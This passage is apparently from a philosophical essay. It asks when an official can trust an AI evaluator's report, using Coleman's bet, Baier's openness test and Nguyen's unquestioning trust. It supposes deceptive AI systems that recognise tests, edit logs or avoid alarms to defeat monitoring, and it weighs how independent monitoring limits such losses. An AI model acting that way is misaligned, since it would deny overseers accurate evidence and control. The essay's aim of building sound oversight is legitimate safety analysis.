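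A good track record could show that an evaluator's error rate is below one in ten, but hardly that it is below one in a thousand. By the 3/n bound, the first would take about 30 correct reports with no wrong ones, and the second about 3,000. An evaluator might reach 30 in a few years, if people could find out which reports were right, but it is hard to imagine any evaluator reaching 3,000.

Testing the system itself many more times might not help. Suppose the official thinks there is a 1% chance that the system is deceptive and can recognise every test. Both such a system and an honest one would pass every test, so after another million passes the chance would still be 1%. The official's confidence would stay at 0.99, which is ample for benefit payments but leaves ten times the acceptable doubt for tax records.

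Permanent losses make this problem worse. A wrong payment is a one-time loss that staff can correct. A leaked tax record can harm people for the rest of their lives, while another year with the system brings only another year's savings. A bank that makes hundreds of loans can reasonably focus on its average result, because profits from the good loans can cover a bad one. A department can't make up for a leak by calculating later payments correctly. If anything, the official should demand more than 0.999.

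Coleman also observes that people look for information to move their estimate of p further from the point where the decision could go either way. This gives the official a reason to stop checking, even in a short chain where the last link still matters. If the official is 98% confident about the benefit payments, and the worst result of another check would lower this to 95%, the check can't change the decision and isn't worth doing.

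All of this requires a value for p. Furlong points out in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought* that calculative accounts of trust assume people can attach a probability to any future event. The official may have no good grounds for choosing 0.99 over 0.999. But discovering this is useful, because the whole decision about the tax records depends on the difference.

### The objection that trust is not a bet

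Many philosophers would say that the banker was not trusting anybody. Dormandy (2020), in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on trust and knowledge, explains that they class views like Coleman's as accounts of mere reliance, an attitude people can also have towards a chair. The stock example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk. They relied on him but would have had no cause to feel betrayed if he had overslept. Someone who trusts another person usually expects something *of* them, as well as predicting what they will do.

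Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust*, imagines an old-fashioned husband who leaves the children's upbringing to his wife. If he concludes that she follows his wishes only because she fears punishment, he has stopped trusting her and is relying on his power to threaten. Karen Jones thought that trust was a kind of optimism. On her 1996 account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a person who trusts a neighbour with garden tools is optimistic that the tools will come back, whether or not they believe they will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her warning that optimism limits what people will infer about someone's likely behaviour, so they may fail to see the truth.

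These philosophers seem right about what people usually mean by trust between friends or spouses. But the official must decide whether to act on the report, and could lose something either way, regardless of attitude. If optimism makes people overlook bad signs, the official would do better without it. So Coleman's rule is still useful for deciding when to act on an unchecked link, even if it is a poor account of trust.

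*The Reasons of Trust* (Hieronymi, 2008) raises a difficulty that matters more to the official. Hieronymi grants that every collective enterprise requires trust, and that trusting someone can strengthen a relationship or spare their feelings. But these benefits are not the reasons for which one person trusts another to do a particular thing. Those reasons have to concern whether the person is trustworthy in the matter at hand, and the more someone has to rely on the usefulness of trust instead, the less they trust. Dormandy retells Hieronymi's example of a guest who accepts a dinner invitation and then receives another for the same evening. The host hears about the second invitation and is pleasantly surprised when the guest turns up. The guest could reasonably be dismayed, because the surprise shows that the host did not trust them to come.

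Suppose a minister tells the official that the department has to trust the report because the new system will save money and the contract for the old one is about to end. These facts increase G in the bet but don't change p. They might make it reasonable to use the system, but they aren't a reason to believe that it is honest. The minister is asking for what Hieronymi calls "entrusting", which means acting as if one trusted.

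Some philosophers allow practical reasons a larger role. Longworth's *Faith in Kant* (2014) explores Kant's view that there can be practical reasons for holding that somebody is trustworthy, even without evidence. Dormandy describes a father who leaves his teenage daughter in charge of the house for a weekend to teach her to be trustworthy, although he thinks she will probably wreck it. She also imagines someone hanging from a cliff who trusts their bitterest enemy to pull them up, because the only alternative is to fall. But when the risk is too great or there may be better options, she thinks a person does need evidence that the other will come through. The official is usually in that position, because the department can keep its existing staff on the job and the people whose records might leak have not agreed to bear that risk to help someone become trustworthy.

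### Whether the truster would notice a failure

The bet describes a single decision, but the official may rely on the system for years, and the odds can change in that time. Trust is responsive if the truster would notice a defeater and act on it. Kappel and Coliva both require something like this for trust to be reasonable, but it gives less protection when failures are less likely to show.

Suppose the official is 90% confident in the evaluator's report. Suppose also that if the report is wrong, there is a 90% chance that a sign of the error will reach the official within a year, and that if it is right, no such sign will appear. After a year without a sign, the official's confidence should rise to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 98.9%. If a wrong report would produce a sign only half the time, the figure is 94.7%. If it would never produce one, confidence should stay at 90%, however attentive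 the official has been.

Other people's confidence is a poor guide to what deserves trust. Coleman recalls that in the early 1950s, sociology professors at Columbia University had little contact with their graduate students but often discussed them among themselves. One professor's good opinion of a student would persuade a second, who would persuade a third, and the first would then take the third's view as independent confirmation. The student's reputation rose until a professor saw some disappointing work, and then it collapsed. Government departments could easily make the same mistake with an AI system if each bought it because the others had. The official would learn more from the system's performance, or from people with no stake in its success.

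Someone who keeps watch like this may no longer be trusting. Wallbank and Reisner, in *Trust, Testimony, and Reasons for Belief*, discuss someone who hires a private investigator to find out whether a business partner is stealing. They argue that searching for evidence in this way is inconsistent with one important kind of trust. Other precautions may leave trust intact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts secretly following someone to make sure they drive straight home, which seems to end trust, with buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car, which doesn't.

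Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* makes the problem sharper by arguing that one kind of trust is an attitude of not questioning that something will do its job. Someone with this attitude is disposed both to accept at once that the thing will work and to turn aside doubts about this. A nervous beginner and an experienced climber may hang from the same rope, but only the experienced climber has stopped thinking about it. After a car accident, Nguyen thought no worse of other drivers and relied on them just as much, but could no longer take them for granted. People need this attitude because they don't have enough attention to question everything they depend on.

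Nguyen says that trust of this kind resists doubts but still gives way to strong ones, and that it is compatible with general questions about reliability. A researcher who studies the failings of human memory still trusts her own memory if she doesn't question what she remembers having for breakfast. Similarly, the official could accept each of the system's calculations without checking it while a colleague reviewed the system's overall performance every few months.

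The resistance is still a danger, because a well-hidden failure may leave only small signs. Andres Freund discovered the back door in xz because he didn't dismiss a half-second delay. The official can reduce this danger by deciding in advance what will reopen the question, such as a gap in the logs, the evaluator losing its access, or a new version of the system. New versions matter because the way a trusted technology works can change without its users knowing, as Nguyen says of search engines. Someone also needs to be responsible for acting on the signs, since OpenAI's staff saw some before the July 2026 incident but didn't understand them.

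### Whether trust would survive openness

Baier's test for whether a trust relationship is morally decent is whether it could survive each party knowing what the other relies on. If a husband relies on his wife's fear and she finds out, she will probably look for ways to protect herself from him. If she relies on him not noticing what she is doing, that will stop working once he knows about it. But if each relies on the other's love or concern for their children, finding this out will probably strengthen the relationship. The test does not require people to reveal everything they rely on, only that the relationship could survive if they did.

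Suppose an evaluator relies on the developer's engineers to answer questions fully because they take pride in their work and want to find the system's faults. Telling them so would do no harm. But suppose the evaluator relies on the developer not having realised how much the logs reveal. If the developer found out, it might provide much shorter logs next time. The developer, in turn, may be relying on the evaluator to keep its criticism mild because it needs access next year. A self-respecting evaluator would resent learning that, and might become harder to manage.

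Surprise tests are a less obvious case. They depend on the developer not knowing their contents, but both sides can know this and still be satisfied with the arrangement. Baier allows for such exceptions. For example, some fear is proper in people's relations with the police, and some ignorance in their relations with security services.

Trust between an evaluator and a developer might also pass the test while harming the public. METR has disclosed that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that this affected some of its drafting. Both sides know this, and the relationship has survived. But the official relying on the report is outside that relationship. Baier admits that her test covers only two people at a time and ignores the network of trust around them. The official could extend it by asking whether they would still trust the report if they knew what the developer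 and the evaluator want from each other. METR's disclosure makes this possible. Crypto AG's foreign customers could not have usefully asked the same question, because they did not know who owned the company.

Evaluators often rely on an AI system's ignorance, because many tests work only if the system doesn't recognise them. Baier lists ignorance among the qualities that people tend to lose once they learn that others depend on them, and a system that knew it might be tested at any moment would have reason to look for signs of a test. Evaluators can't easily avoid relying on ignorance, but they shouldn't expect a method that depends on it to keep working.

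Passing the test doesn't show that anyone is right, since an evaluator and a developer who are completely open with each other may both have overlooked the same fault. Reliance can also be reasonable without decent trust. Two countries that inspect each other's warheads may each rely on the other's fear of being caught, and still have good reason to accept what a well-designed detector displays. Baier doubts whether people should always apply the test, because trust is "a fragile plant" and inspecting its roots can kill it. She suggests applying the test only where there is already some distrust, but calls this a risky bet on the justice of the system one lives in. That caution makes sense in a marriage, but a developer and an evaluator can put most of what they expect from each other in writing, and it would be worrying if their relationship couldn't withstand that.

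### Catching and undoing mistakes

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that we should help people judge who is honest, competent and reliable rather than try to increase trust in general, because people are worse off if they trust those who don't deserve it. She also thinks this judgement doesn't require affection. Nguyen cites her example of a patient who trusts a doctor for being professional, without expecting any goodwill. By this standard, a campaign to raise officials' confidence in AI evaluators would do harm unless the evaluators deserved it. Holding evaluators to account would help more, because people who have to explain their methods and answer for their errors leave evidence that others can judge.

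Accountability can be weaker or stronger. Coleman distinguishes advisers, who lose only their credibility if they are wrong, from guarantors, who bear the loss. Hambros was a guarantor, so the bank in Amsterdam did not need to know anything about the shipowner. Evaluators are normally advisers. One that had to pay for its mistakes would have a stronger reason to be careful, but, like an insurer, it could not make up for leaked tax records.

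People can also reduce how much they would lose if their trust proved misplaced. In another of Coleman's examples, a farmer's baling machine breaks down with rain on the way, and a second farmer, who has never met him, brings his own machine and bales the hay for the price of the fuel. The second farmer is trusting a stranger to return the favour one day. But he drives the machine himself, so he risks an afternoon's work and very little damage to his equipment.

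The official can do something similar with the tax records. Suppose that monitoring costs almost nothing and would catch 99% of leaks before any data left the department. The average loss if the system is deceptive then falls from 999 times the gain to about ten times, and p has to exceed only about 0.91. An official who is 95% confident in the evaluator's report could reasonably go ahead. The evidence that the system is honest is no better than before, but going ahead now requires less confidence in it. The department could reduce the loss further by starting with a few records, or by delaying each release long enough for somebody to stop it.

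This works only if the monitoring doesn't depend on the system being monitored. If a deceptive system could edit the logs or avoid setting off the alarm, the monitoring would miss the cases it was meant to catch. The loss would again be 999 times the gain, though the official would still believe it was only ten times. With p at 0.95, using the system would lose about 49 times the gain on average (0.95 − 0.05 × 999). The same danger arises when the last link is a company that decides which incidents to report, because failures may occur that the official never hears about.

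Trust with little evidence behind it can be reasonable when people will discover failures and can undo them, provided the evidence of failure comes from a source other than the one being trusted. If a program monitors an AI system, people must trust that program without a further check, but it can be much simpler than the AI system.

### Which tests matter most

Any deliberate decision to trust seems to require a rough version of Coleman's rule, though not actual numbers. It is hard to see how trust could be reasonable if the reasons for it were too weak for the stakes, which include the lack of a better option, as on the cliff. Trust that continues over time also requires responsiveness, because good odds can become bad. Responsiveness matters less for a single irreversible act, such as the payment for the ship.

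Openness and accountability help but aren't strictly necessary, as the warhead inspectors' reliance on an old processor shows. Recovery isn't necessary either when the evidence is strong. But when nobody can raise p far enough, as with the tax records, the official must either find a way to limit the loss or not use the system.

These tests can conflict. Close monitoring makes trust more responsive but may damage the goodwill that makes people volunteer information. Severe penalties can make a developer more careful but can also lead it to hide mistakes. Baier makes a similar point about the husband, whose frequent punishments would destabilise the relationship. When a loss would be permanent, it seems better to put detection first, even if this means promising lighter penalties to people who report their own errors early.

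Someone who believes that trust comes before evidence can easily accept responsiveness, and will probably like Baier's advice to leave healthy trust alone. They can't accept Coleman's rule as an account of how trust begins, because a small child has no probabilities to put into it. But the parents in Coliva's example, who ask for a babysitter's references because a mistake would be terrible, already base how much evidence they need on the stakes.

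People who think evidence should decide whom we rely on will like the rule, as long as p is based on evidence about this evaluator or similar ones. They would agree with Hieronymi that the system's usefulness is no evidence about whether it is honest. They could accept Nguyen's unquestioning attitude as a way to save effort once the evidence has been gathered, and treat openness as evidence about motives. In the tax records case, they would probably have to tell the official to refuse, unless someone found a way to reduce the loss.

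People who want to reduce what must be trusted would start by limiting the possible loss. They would restrict which records the system could reach and have a small, public program do the monitoring. They would still need to know how likely the parts they can't check are to fail. They would also need to respond when problems are found, since even a small program can have bugs, as Lean's kernel did, and a quick fix protects only the users who install it.
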